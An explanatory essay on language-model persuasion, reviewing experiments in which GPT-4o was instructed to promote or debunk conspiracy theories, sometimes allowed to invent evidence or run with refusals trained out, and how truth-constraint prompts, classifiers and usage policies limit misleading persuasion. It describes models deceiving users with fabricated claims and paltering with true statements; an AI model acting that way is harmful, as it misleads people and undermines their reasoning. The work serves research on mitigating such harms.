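# Persuasive language models as a dual-use technology: design limits on misleading persuasion and whether commercial labs will adopt them

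## What dual-use persuasion means and who controls it

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. They can change people's minds in conversation. Researchers call this capability dual-use because it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The same model can talk a person out of a false belief or into one, depending on its instructions.

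In an experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, one participant rated their confidence that "the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior" at 49 on a scale of 0 to 100. Chemtrails are chemicals that aircraft supposedly release on purpose. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then argued for the theory under instructions that allowed it to invent evidence, and the rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to rebut the false claims from the first, and the rating fell to 10. The participant had also read a notice that the AI might have used false information, so argument alone may not explain the whole fall. The researchers used the same model both times and changed only the text they gave it beforehand. These shifts were extreme. On average, the model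 moved people by about 12 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and about 13 when it argued against one.

Before these experiments, persuasive AI had seemed mostly beneficial. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, then responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months, which surprised psychologists who had thought evidence could hardly change such beliefs.

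*Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* cites reporting inconsistencies and differences between the article and its published analysis in the criteria for screening out participants. The researchers say their findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand deposited corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from the 2,190 first reported, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

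How much this matters outside the laboratory depends on how many people ask chatbots factual questions. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Political use is much less common. In October, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults, something like 20 million people, were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. On the eve of the vote, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Worldwide, weekly use of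 chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026), though only 1% of people call AI their main source.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is used here as a neutral term for communication that aims to change what someone believes or does. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish persuasion from coercion, which relies on threats or on incentives that a person cannot refuse, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. A person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion.

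They distinguish two forms of persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but manipulation need not involve falsehood. For example, someone may play on a friend's guilt to get a favour without changing any of the friend's beliefs.

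A common philosophical definition requires manipulation to be intentional. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative AI output by its likely effect on the reader. This is sensible, because otherwise every case would depend on whether a language model can intend anything.

The two forms differ in the harm they do. Outcome harm is damage from what a person comes to believe or do, and either form can cause it. Good arguments for a healthier diet, for example, may lead one reader toward an eating disorder. Process harm is damage done to the person's autonomy or reasoning by the influence itself, and on this account only manipulation causes it. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong in itself for this reason, although other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

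The conspiracy experiments show how one of the two harms can occur without the other. The prompt for arguing against a conspiracy theory also allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. If a participant gave up a false theory because of evidence the model had invented, their belief would be truer, but the model would still have manipulated them. Someone who cares only about whether beliefs end up true will see no problem with this, but someone who cares about how they were changed will want a limit on how models argue, even for true conclusions.

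Forbidding models to persuade people about whole topics, such as dieting or conspiracy theories, would stop helpful persuasion along with harmful persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of persuading users to track calories. The same advice can help one person reach a healthy weight and put another, who is already underweight, in more danger. Similarly, a filter that blocked all talk of chemtrails would have blocked the correction as well as the lie.

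Classifying persuasion by its process also has difficulties, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Real conversations mix the two forms. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. Paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true, is harder still to classify. It is manipulation by the definitions above, but a reader who checks the claims one at a time will not detect it.

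### Restricting the capability or steering its use

Costello and colleagues call persuasive capacity "fundamentally dual-use". People draw two different practical lessons from that.

One option is to restrict the capability. A developer could hold back models that persuade too well, limit who has access to them, or train them to be less convincing. None of these measures depends on later users behaving well. But Costello and colleagues, summarising several earlier experiments, conclude that models persuade chiefly by setting out large amounts of relevant evidence clearly. Tutors do the same, as do doctors explaining a treatment. It is hard to see how a developer could remove that ability and keep a useful product, and removing it would also take away the model's ability to debunk false claims. El-Sayed and colleagues also point to demand for persuasion in educational coaching, weight management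 and skills training.

The other lesson is to leave the capability in place and steer its use. El-Sayed and colleagues propose to do this by targeting particular mechanisms of persuasion, starting with those most likely to do process harm. They rank deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering and gaslighting, highest. Building trust, presenting the model as human-like and changing how people see their choices rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting a sound argument to its reader does not by itself impair the reader's judgement, though it can make a manipulative message more effective. They based the ranking on judgement, not measurement, and present it as open to challenge.

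The 2026 experiments provide some support for steering. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its success at promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its debunking stayed about as effective as before. But somebody has to give that instruction, and the person able to give it may be the one who wants to mislead. Steering therefore depends on how much control the developer or deployer has over the model.

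### Who sets a model's behaviour

Three parties have some control over how a language model persuades people. The developer trains the model, the deployer (a business or person) builds a service on it, and the user sends it messages. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

The earliest stage is post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it behaves, including what it refuses to do. Here a developer can train in a truth constraint, meaning a requirement to persuade only with accurate claims, that stays with the model whatever service it is used in. The developer has the most control over this stage, but training on human ratings, a standard method, can also work against accuracy. El-Sayed and colleagues note that it can teach models to project false confidence and to side with the user. Other organisations can also retrain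 a model after its developer has finished. For one of the 2026 experiments, FAR.AI, a separate research organisation, retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove nearly all its refusals.

The system prompt comes next. It contains the standing instructions that a developer or business gives a model before the user speaks. The developer writes it for its own chatbot, and the deployer writes it for other products. Anyone who uses a model through its programming interface can also write one, which in effect makes them a deployer. The truth constraint in the 2026 experiments was a few lines of text in the system prompt. Such a constraint is quick and easy to add, but El-Sayed and colleagues warn that prompts are fragile and that there is no principled reason to expect them to work reliably. It also does nothing to stop a deployer who leaves it out or writes the opposite instruction.

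Once a model is in service, its developer can monitor conversations that run on the developer's own servers, and a deployer can monitor those in its own product. Staff could not read so many conversations, so the work falls largely to classifiers, programs that sort text into categories and could flag, for example, gaslighting or invented expertise. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest building them either by describing the manipulative mechanisms to an existing model and asking it to look for them, or by training a model on labelled examples. They cite a training method that performed well with as few as 80 examples, but they also report that a determined adversary can exploit classifiers built from a description or a handful of examples. Monitoring also cannot show what users do with the text outside the service, such as copying a campaign message and sending it to thousands of voters.

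Usage policies are the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. They apply to deployers, who write the system prompt and so are not bound by a truth constraint placed in it. A deployer who writes a misleading prompt may be breaking the terms of access and can lose that access, but only if the developer's monitoring detects the breach. In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues observed that usage policies dealt mainly with outcome harms, such as by prohibiting content that encourages self-harm, and that companies had paid much less attention to the process of persuasion.

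The developer alone decides whether to release a model, to whom, and in what form. Persuasion evaluations, which test how often a model attempts manipulation and how well those attempts succeed, are most directly relevant to this decision, although developers can also use the results to adjust post-training or build better classifiers. For the results to have any effect, someone has to decide either beforehand what result would be bad enough to delay a release, or afterwards how to respond.

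A developer can also give up much of its control by publishing a model's parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then retrain this open-weight model, write its system prompt and run it without monitoring. The developer may still attach a licence, but it can't enforce the licence by closing a user's account.

Ordinary users control little beyond their own questions. They can check what a chatbot tells them, but the Reuters Institute's figures imply that fewer than half of those who use chatbots for news regularly click through to the original source, and a third ask the chatbot itself to judge whether a source is reliable. Asking the chatbot is worrying if it has instructions to mislead. Costello and colleagues also doubt that people can fact-check a model's claims during a conversation.

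Most of the control lies with companies that sell models or services built on them. Costello and colleagues conclude that making models favour the truth may be technically possible but will take "sustained, deliberate design choices". In 2026 they tested four leading models, each from a different developer. When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, one mostly refused and three mostly complied. A commercial model can therefore be built to mostly refuse such instructions, but this is far from standard.

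## How models persuade, and whether truth has an advantage

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the view that models persuade mainly by giving evidence. They also suggest that people respond to a false claim much as they respond to a true one when a model delivers both with the same confidence and detail. That would weaken the reasonable argument that accurate claims are naturally more convincing because their defenders have more real evidence to choose from. If accurate claims did have that advantage, developers would have less to do to limit misleading persuasion.

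### Persuasion by volume of evidence

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the UK. They used 707 statements of political opinion, balanced between left and right, on subjects such as mortgage costs and public sector strikes. They took some from the polling company YouGov, had GPT-4o draft others, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on that scale. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

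To find out what makes a model persuasive, the researchers gave it one of eight prompts at random. Under the basic prompt, the model only had to be as persuasive as possible. Under others, it had to use stories, connect its argument to the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or draw out the listener's own experiences (deep canvassing). The information prompt, under which it had to concentrate on facts and evidence, worked best. It moved people by 10.60 points, against 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next best strategy beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than it. Those two methods may still work well for human canvassers, as people may find empathy less convincing from a machine.

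Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The most persuasive model they tested, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

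These figures don't quite prove that the claims persuade people. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence could also persuade by making a model sound more expert or better organised. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies is high (0.77), but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there are so few strategies to compare.

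Separate work makes this interpretation more credible. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied features of the debunking conversations described earlier across eight groups, with 1,297 participants in all. Debunking still worked after most of the changes, and its effect came mainly from the factual content of the model's replies.

The results favour research finding that new information moves most people in its direction, whatever they believed beforehand. Many political psychologists would have predicted otherwise, because theories of motivated reasoning hold that people resist evidence that threatens their political identity, so appeals to identity and values should work better than facts. The results also suggest that a model might argue better than a person because it can produce relevant information on almost any subject within seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues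 expected for this reason that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that result for typed conversation.

Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less than many people had feared. Worries about political persuasion have often centred on personalisation since the controversy over Cambridge Analytica, a firm accused of using personal data to target voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three forms of it. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included such details along with age, politics and other facts about the person, and trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.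 This fits the low rank El-Sayed and colleagues gave personalisation and suggests that banning it would leave most of a model's persuasive power intact, though it doesn't settle how harmful personalisation is.

Size mattered somewhat more. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points, more than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training. This could have happened without OpenAI aiming at persuasion, and a developer that doesn't measure persuasiveness could release a much more persuasive model without noticing.

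One month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift in opinion. The effect faded faster than in the 2024 debunking experiment, where the drop in belief lasted at least two months. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, though people probably encounter more messages opposing a political opinion in a month than messages opposing a belief about the moon landings.

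### What the volume costs in accuracy

If models persuade by supplying many claims, it matters how many are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. The researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

Claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. Under the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one and about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

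One method of training for persuasion also lowered accuracy, though by less. A second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would most change the participant's mind, and the system sent that reply. On Meta's open-weight Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, although nothing in the method rewarded false claims. In another method, the researchers trained the same models to imitate successful conversations. This made the models more accurate by 4.89 percentage points but no more persuasive, so training on persuasive material does not always make a model less truthful.

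The researchers also estimated what an actor could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, personalisation and training. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift would be 26.1 points. The system would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30.0% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. (The preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues posted in July 2025 gave 29.7% rather than 30.0%.) Because both the number of claims and the share that are inaccurate would rise, a conversation would contain nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

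The extra claims could account for much of the gain in persuasion. At 0.30 points each, 17 more claims would add about five points, out of a total gain of 6.5. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not hold for every combination of methods.

The fall in accuracy as persuasion rises has two possible explanations. False claims may themselves persuade people, because a model can invent a statistic as striking as its argument requires. Or they may be a by-product of having to keep producing evidence, as the model runs out of solid material and turns to weaker claims.

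Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims persuade better than true ones by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points, but the estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all the conditions, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. Both results fit the by-product explanation.

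However, the direct test was weak. In a conversation with 20 claims, an increase of 2.51 percentage points adds about half a false claim. Even if false claims were twice as persuasive as true ones, the effect of such a small increase would be hard to detect. The analysis across all conditions is probably better evidence, although it is correlational. The researchers say only that they found some evidence for the by-product explanation.

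If the explanation is right, a developer could cut out false claims without losing much persuasive power, as long as there are enough true claims to replace them. For most policy questions there are. A model can argue for or against a higher minimum wage, for example, without inventing anything. There is less good evidence for conspiracy theories, which may be why the instruction to use only accurate claims, mentioned earlier, weakened GPT-4o's case for them but not its case against them.

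### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments used conspiracy theories to test whether truth has an advantage. Policy questions are a poor test because reasonable people disagree about the answers. They call arguing for a conspiracy theory "bunking", by analogy with debunking.

The first two studies followed the same steps. Participants were US adults recruited through an online survey marketplace. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A model condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, because a fair comparison needs participants whose confidence could rise or fall.

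The researchers then randomly assigned each person to bunking or debunking. The model received the participant's description of the theory as its first message, with instructions to argue as a confident expert and not to back down. The instructions for the two sides differed only in the position to defend, and both allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants sent four or five messages on average, over five or six minutes, and then rated the theory again.

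In the first study, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI had retrained to remove its refusals. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. In the second, 814 people talked with the standard GPT-4o. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. Neither study found a reliable difference in size between the two effects, so OpenAI's ordinary safeguards gave truth no detectable advantage.

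Neither study had a group that went without a persuasive conversation, which makes it less certain that bunking and debunking have nearly equal effects. Random assignment establishes that the two kinds of conversation left people about 25 points apart. But the nearly even split of those points comes from comparing each person's ratings before and after the conversation, which assumes that their beliefs would not have changed without it. If thinking about a theory for five minutes is enough to make people a little more doubtful, debunking has less effect than it appears to and bunking has more. The error could equally be in the opposite direction.

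Some successful bunking conversations may also not have promoted a falsehood, because participants chose their own theories. One common choice was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is an open scientific question, unlike the claim that the moon landing was faked.

The debunking model used more accurate evidence but was no more persuasive on average. With the safeguards removed, 26.5% of the claims supporting a conspiracy theory were rated false, compared with 11.8% of those against, so most of the bunking model's evidence was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages. This fits the by-product explanation, but it can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the data and hadn't assigned conversations to be accurate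 or inaccurate.

Costello and colleagues describe the process as truth-blind from the receiver's side, meaning that people respond to statements that look like facts, whether or not they are. This seems the most natural reading of both sets of experiments. It is usually sensible to be convinced by detailed evidence from someone who appears to know the subject, but this goes wrong when the speaker can produce the detail without effort.

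Debunking's one advantage on belief was that it was more likely than bunking to produce very large changes, such as shifts of 40 points or more. Since the averages were nearly the same, debunking must have moved some other participants less than bunking did. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds substantially. One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that a single good fact can refute a theory but no single fact can establish one.

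Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Pooling their four studies, Costello and colleagues estimated the gap in belief between bunking and debunking for each kind of participant. It ranged from 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter to 39.1 in the most persuadable. Attitudes towards AI were the best predictors. People who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent users moved less. More education gave slight protection. Age, race, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference, although public discussion tends to assume that conspiracy theories are a problem of one political side. The gap also varied by subject, at 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for theories about a cover-up at Area 51, a US military site.

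### What people are willing to post

Truth did much better when Costello and colleagues looked at what people would say in public. In the fourth study, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their conspiracy theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models from different developers judged whether each post argued for or against the theory, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The researchers counted a person as willing to share a post if their rating was above 50.

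After debunking, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Bunking had little effect. With each of the two models that did most to promote the theories, willingness to share a supporting post rose by less than nine points, and neither increase was statistically significant. This study used four newer models, one of which usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions. Even when conversations in which a model didn't argue its assigned side were excluded, debunking changed posting about three times as much as bunking did.

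Bunking and debunking moved private belief by about the same amount, so belief change doesn't explain the difference. Even among people whose belief did not move in the model's direction, debunking had a clear advantage in what they would post. Costello and colleagues think reputation is the likely explanation. Sharing false stories can damage a person's credibility, so someone who comes to half-believe a theory may still keep quiet about it. A conversation that raises doubts gives them another reason not to share it, but one that makes the theory seem more plausible doesn't remove the risk to their reputation.

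This matters for how far false beliefs would spread. If misled people rarely share their new beliefs, a bunking chatbot has to reach each person directly, while a debunking chatbot gets some help from the people it persuades. But for ethical reasons the researchers could not let participants publish conspiracy theories, so they measured stated intentions about hypothetical posts. They cite earlier work in which such intentions tracked real sharing fairly well. They also argue that participants weren't just trying to please them, since that should have inflated the bunking results too. But people may still be readier to tell a researcher that they would share a correction than that they would share a rumour. False beliefs can also do harm without being shared, since someone who privately decides that a vaccine is a plot may refuse it.

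### Whether users notice or mind

In the first two studies, participants rated the bunking model more favorably than the debunking model, even though it had misled them. They found its arguments stronger and more informative, and the model itself more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after bunking than after debunking.

The July 2026 version of the paper contains another analysis that appears to reverse this result. It pools all four studies, leaves out conversations in which the model did not argue its assigned side, and combines ratings of argument strength, informativeness, collaboration and impartiality into one score. The debunking model scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than the bunking model on this combined measure and 0.09 higher on trust, but the paper's abstract and discussion present only the result favouring bunking.

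The two findings could both be correct. The pooled analysis includes later studies with different instructions and newer models, and it adds impartiality to the score. Debunking's lead was about the same in accurate and inaccurate conversations, so there is little evidence that the findings differ because participants disliked the more blatant inventions of some newer models. One of the analyses could also contain an error. Until the researchers reconcile the findings, it is not safe to conclude that users prefer the misleading model, or the opposite. But a company that relied on satisfaction ratings could easily fail to notice that its chatbot was misleading people, because the difference is small even in the analysis that favours debunking.

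### From experiments to ordinary life

Even if all these results are right, persuasive chatbots may not change much. Participants were paid to talk with one model for a few minutes, heard no reply from the other side, and in most cases gave their opinion straight afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues think the most important limit on their findings may be whether people would choose to give a chatbot their attention. Long conversations full of information persuade best, but it is unclear how many people would sit through one about politics without payment. Hackenburg and colleagues also point to early work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues suggesting that the most persuasive conditions may be the hardest to bring about.

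Evidence on ordinary use gives this doubt some support. Few US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections, and the number who would debate immigration with one for nine minutes must be much smaller.

Two details from the experiments count against the strongest version of the doubt. Participants in the UK experiments could have stopped after two turns and kept their fee, but they continued for seven on average. That suggests some interest, although people who sign up for paid surveys are not representative of busy voters. More importantly, a model can persuade without a conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and conversation added 2.94. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.60. Reading a single message therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the effect. People who read the summary at the top of their search results are also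 reading a short message from a model, without having agreed to a political discussion. However, the researchers had made sure that participants read the messages in the experiments.

Experiments during real elections give a better idea of how far the results carry over. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*), randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the 2024 US presidential race, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points towards him. In the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, opposing voters shifted by around ten points.

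The US effects are much smaller than those for policy issues, but larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. This may be because people are harder to persuade when they already know a lot. Earlier research on campaigns found that information about unfamiliar candidates persuades best, and few Americans in 2024 had much left to learn about Trump. If so, persuasion should be most effective in local races and on obscure ballot measures, which receive the least scrutiny. Lin and colleagues found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

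Here too, the models relied mainly on relevant facts and evidence to persuade people, and became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, models supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opponent. A campaign's chatbot could therefore mislead voters even if no one on the campaign asked it to.

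Someone can rate a policy ten points higher and still do nothing about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour, including whether people signed real petitions after a conversation averaging seven minutes, and found sizable effects. This is the closest the evidence comes to real-world political action, and it makes the attitude results harder to dismiss as people humouring a researcher. But signing a petition at the end of an online study takes seconds, while voting takes more effort and happens later, after weeks of competing messages.

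There is a little evidence that people use debunking bots voluntarily. According to American University's interview with Costello, people have visited the website of DebunkBot, the public version of the 2024 debunking system, to try it on their favourite theories, though those who seek out such a bot may be the people who need it least. David Rand, who helped to create DebunkBot, described versions for the social network Bluesky in an interview carried by To Vima. A user tags a post, the bot assesses whether it is accurate, and anyone who opens the comments can read the answer. This reduces some of the attention problem, because one person's request produces a correction for many readers. It is much less clear that those readers change their minds.

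Several of the main studies also share researchers. Rand is an author of the 2024 debunking article, the UK experiments and the election experiments. That makes independent replication valuable, especially while *Science* has an expression of concern on the 2024 article. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the article's results in two experiments, so the evidence that models can debunk conspiracy theories comes from more than one team. Other researchers have had less time to test the newer finding that models can promote the theories equally well.

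The experiments are strong evidence that models can change the minds of people who engage with them, but weak evidence about how often this happens in daily life. Real users may be easier or harder to persuade than the participants were. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade and people who trust AI were easier, and people who ask chatbots political questions probably include many of both. We would learn far more from a randomised trial inside a chatbot that people already use than from another paid survey. Only the companies that operate the largest chatbots could run such a trial on them.

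## Truth constraints: how they work and where they fail

A truth constraint limits the evidence a model may use but not the position it may argue for. It is meant to weaken the case for false conclusions but not for true ones, which rarely need false evidence. Costello and colleagues tested the simplest version, an instruction in the system prompt, in the third of their 2026 experiments. Despite the instruction, the model could still mislead people with true statements.

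### What the instruction changed

The third experiment repeated the second with 818 new participants, again using the standard GPT-4o. The researchers changed only the prompt. They removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" and should aim for both factual accuracy and successful persuasion. The wording was the same for both sides.

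Nothing checked the model's replies before participants read them, so their accuracy depended on GPT-4o's own judgment. Afterwards, a smaller OpenAI model split each reply into separate claims, set aside opinions, advice and anything too vague to check, and labelled the rest as supporting or opposing the theory. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model with live web search whose ratings tend to agree with those of professional fact-checkers, then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40, and they included only claims that supported the side the model had to argue, typically 10 to 20 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used a cutoff of 50 and included every claim, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

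With the instruction, 5.9% of the claims made for conspiracy theories were false, compared with 22.8% for the same model in the second experiment. Bunking raised belief by 4.55 points, down from 11.9. Debunking lowered belief by 10.98 points, compared with 12.9 before, a difference that could be due to chance.

This comparison is weaker than the ones within each experiment. People were not randomly assigned to the second or third experiment, and the average age was 59 in one and 48 in the other. The third experiment was also not separately preregistered, so its results are labeled exploratory. If the people in it were just harder to persuade, both effects should have shrunk by a similar proportion. Debunking was 15% weaker, and a 15% cut would have taken bunking from 11.9 points to about 10. The new prompt almost certainly explains most of the remaining fall, though the experiment can't show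 whether the added instruction or the missing permission mattered more.

Debunking probably still worked under the truth constraint because it depends on facts, and many true ones are available. In one condition of *Just the facts*, the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, and belief fell by only 3.81 points. When they instead asked for short replies, the model made about a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2 per conversation) and still lowered belief by 13.8 points. A debunking model can therefore give up some claims with little loss of effect, and few of its claims need to be false. For their 2024 debunking article, Costello and colleagues had a professional fact-checker examine 128 claims from a sample of conversations, and 127 were rated true and one misleading.

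### Two causes of the fall in bunking

The average of 4.55 points combines two different kinds of conversation. In 85.2% of bunking conversations, GPT-4o argued for the theory as instructed, but in the other 14.8% it did not. Costello and colleagues read 60 of the latter and found that the model had often begun to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, at least as much as in ordinary debunking.

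From these figures one can work out roughly what happened when the model complied. If *x* is the average change in those conversations, then

0.852*x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which gives *x* ≈ 7.8 points. The researchers' own analysis provides a check. They found that compliant conversations kept 64% of the standard model's effect, and 64% of 11.9 is 7.6.

Bunking lost 7.35 points, about half because of weaker arguments and half because of non-compliance. If the model had always complied but used the weaker arguments, the effect would have been 7.8 points instead of 11.9, so weaker arguments account for about 4.1 points of the loss and non-compliance for the other 3.3. The split changes slightly if the calculation starts with non-compliance instead. With arguments at full strength but the same share of non-compliance, the effect would have been about 8.0 points, which attributes 3.9 points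 of the loss to non-compliance and 3.5 to weaker arguments.

This calculation is approximate because it uses published averages, assumes that the standard model always complies (which is nearly true), and relies on automated compliance ratings that matched human coders' ratings 84% of the time. Still, the result doesn't fit the explanation in the paper's discussion section, which is that the reduction is largely due to non-compliance.

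When a truth instruction makes a chatbot argue against its script, people end up with more accurate beliefs than they started with. But a deployer who wants to mislead people will soon notice a chatbot that does this in one conversation out of seven, and can reword the prompt until it stops. If the instruction instead makes the chatbot's arguments weaker, the deployer may never notice.

Compliance also depended partly on the subject. GPT-4o may have complied more often when there was real evidence for the theory, in which case 7.8 points overstates how persuasive it could be for a typical one. The researchers therefore compared compliant bunking conversations with debunking conversations in which the model would also have complied if asked to bunk. Bunking was still 3.09 points weaker, but the 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 6.12. So truth seems to have had some advantage even when the model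 complied, although the evidence is thin.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Persuaders argued for right or wrong answers, and they conceded much more often when they had to defend a wrong one. Across 677 disagreements with participants, language models were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the concessions, because a model may have conceded only when the participant understood the question too well to be persuaded. But participants who were unsure of their answer moved about as easily towards a wrong answer as a right one. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure, which may explain why truth had no advantage in their experiments until they constrained the model.

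### True statements that mislead

The constrained model still raised belief in conspiracy theories when nearly everything it said was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of its bunking conversations, belief rose by 5.12 points. Some of that increase may be harmless, since a few of the theories had real evidence behind them. But Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o was also paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

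*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information. A homeowner who doesn't mention a leaking roof to a buyer is lying by omission. One who truthfully says "we haven't had a drop of water in here all summer", after a summer without rain, is paltering. Rogers told the Harvard Gazette, in *deceiving with the truth* (2014), that paltering has the same effect as lying but that people who do it may feel less deceptive. Paltering also satisfies the wording of an instruction to be accurate.

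Suppose a model has to argue that a town council slows down the town hall clock to keep people in the shops. It could point out that the clock was four minutes slow last December, that December is the shops' busiest month, that the council pays the man who maintains the clock, and that the council did not release his maintenance log when a resident asked for it. All four statements are true, but they leave out that the clock is four minutes slow all year, that the council pays for the upkeep of every public clock, and that the man has never kept a log. A fact-checker who checked each statement separately would pass all four, and a reader could still easily suspect a plot.

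Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. Their instruction improved local truth much more reliably than global truth. The 5.9% rate of false claims measures only local truth, so a model that misled people using only true claims would score 0%.

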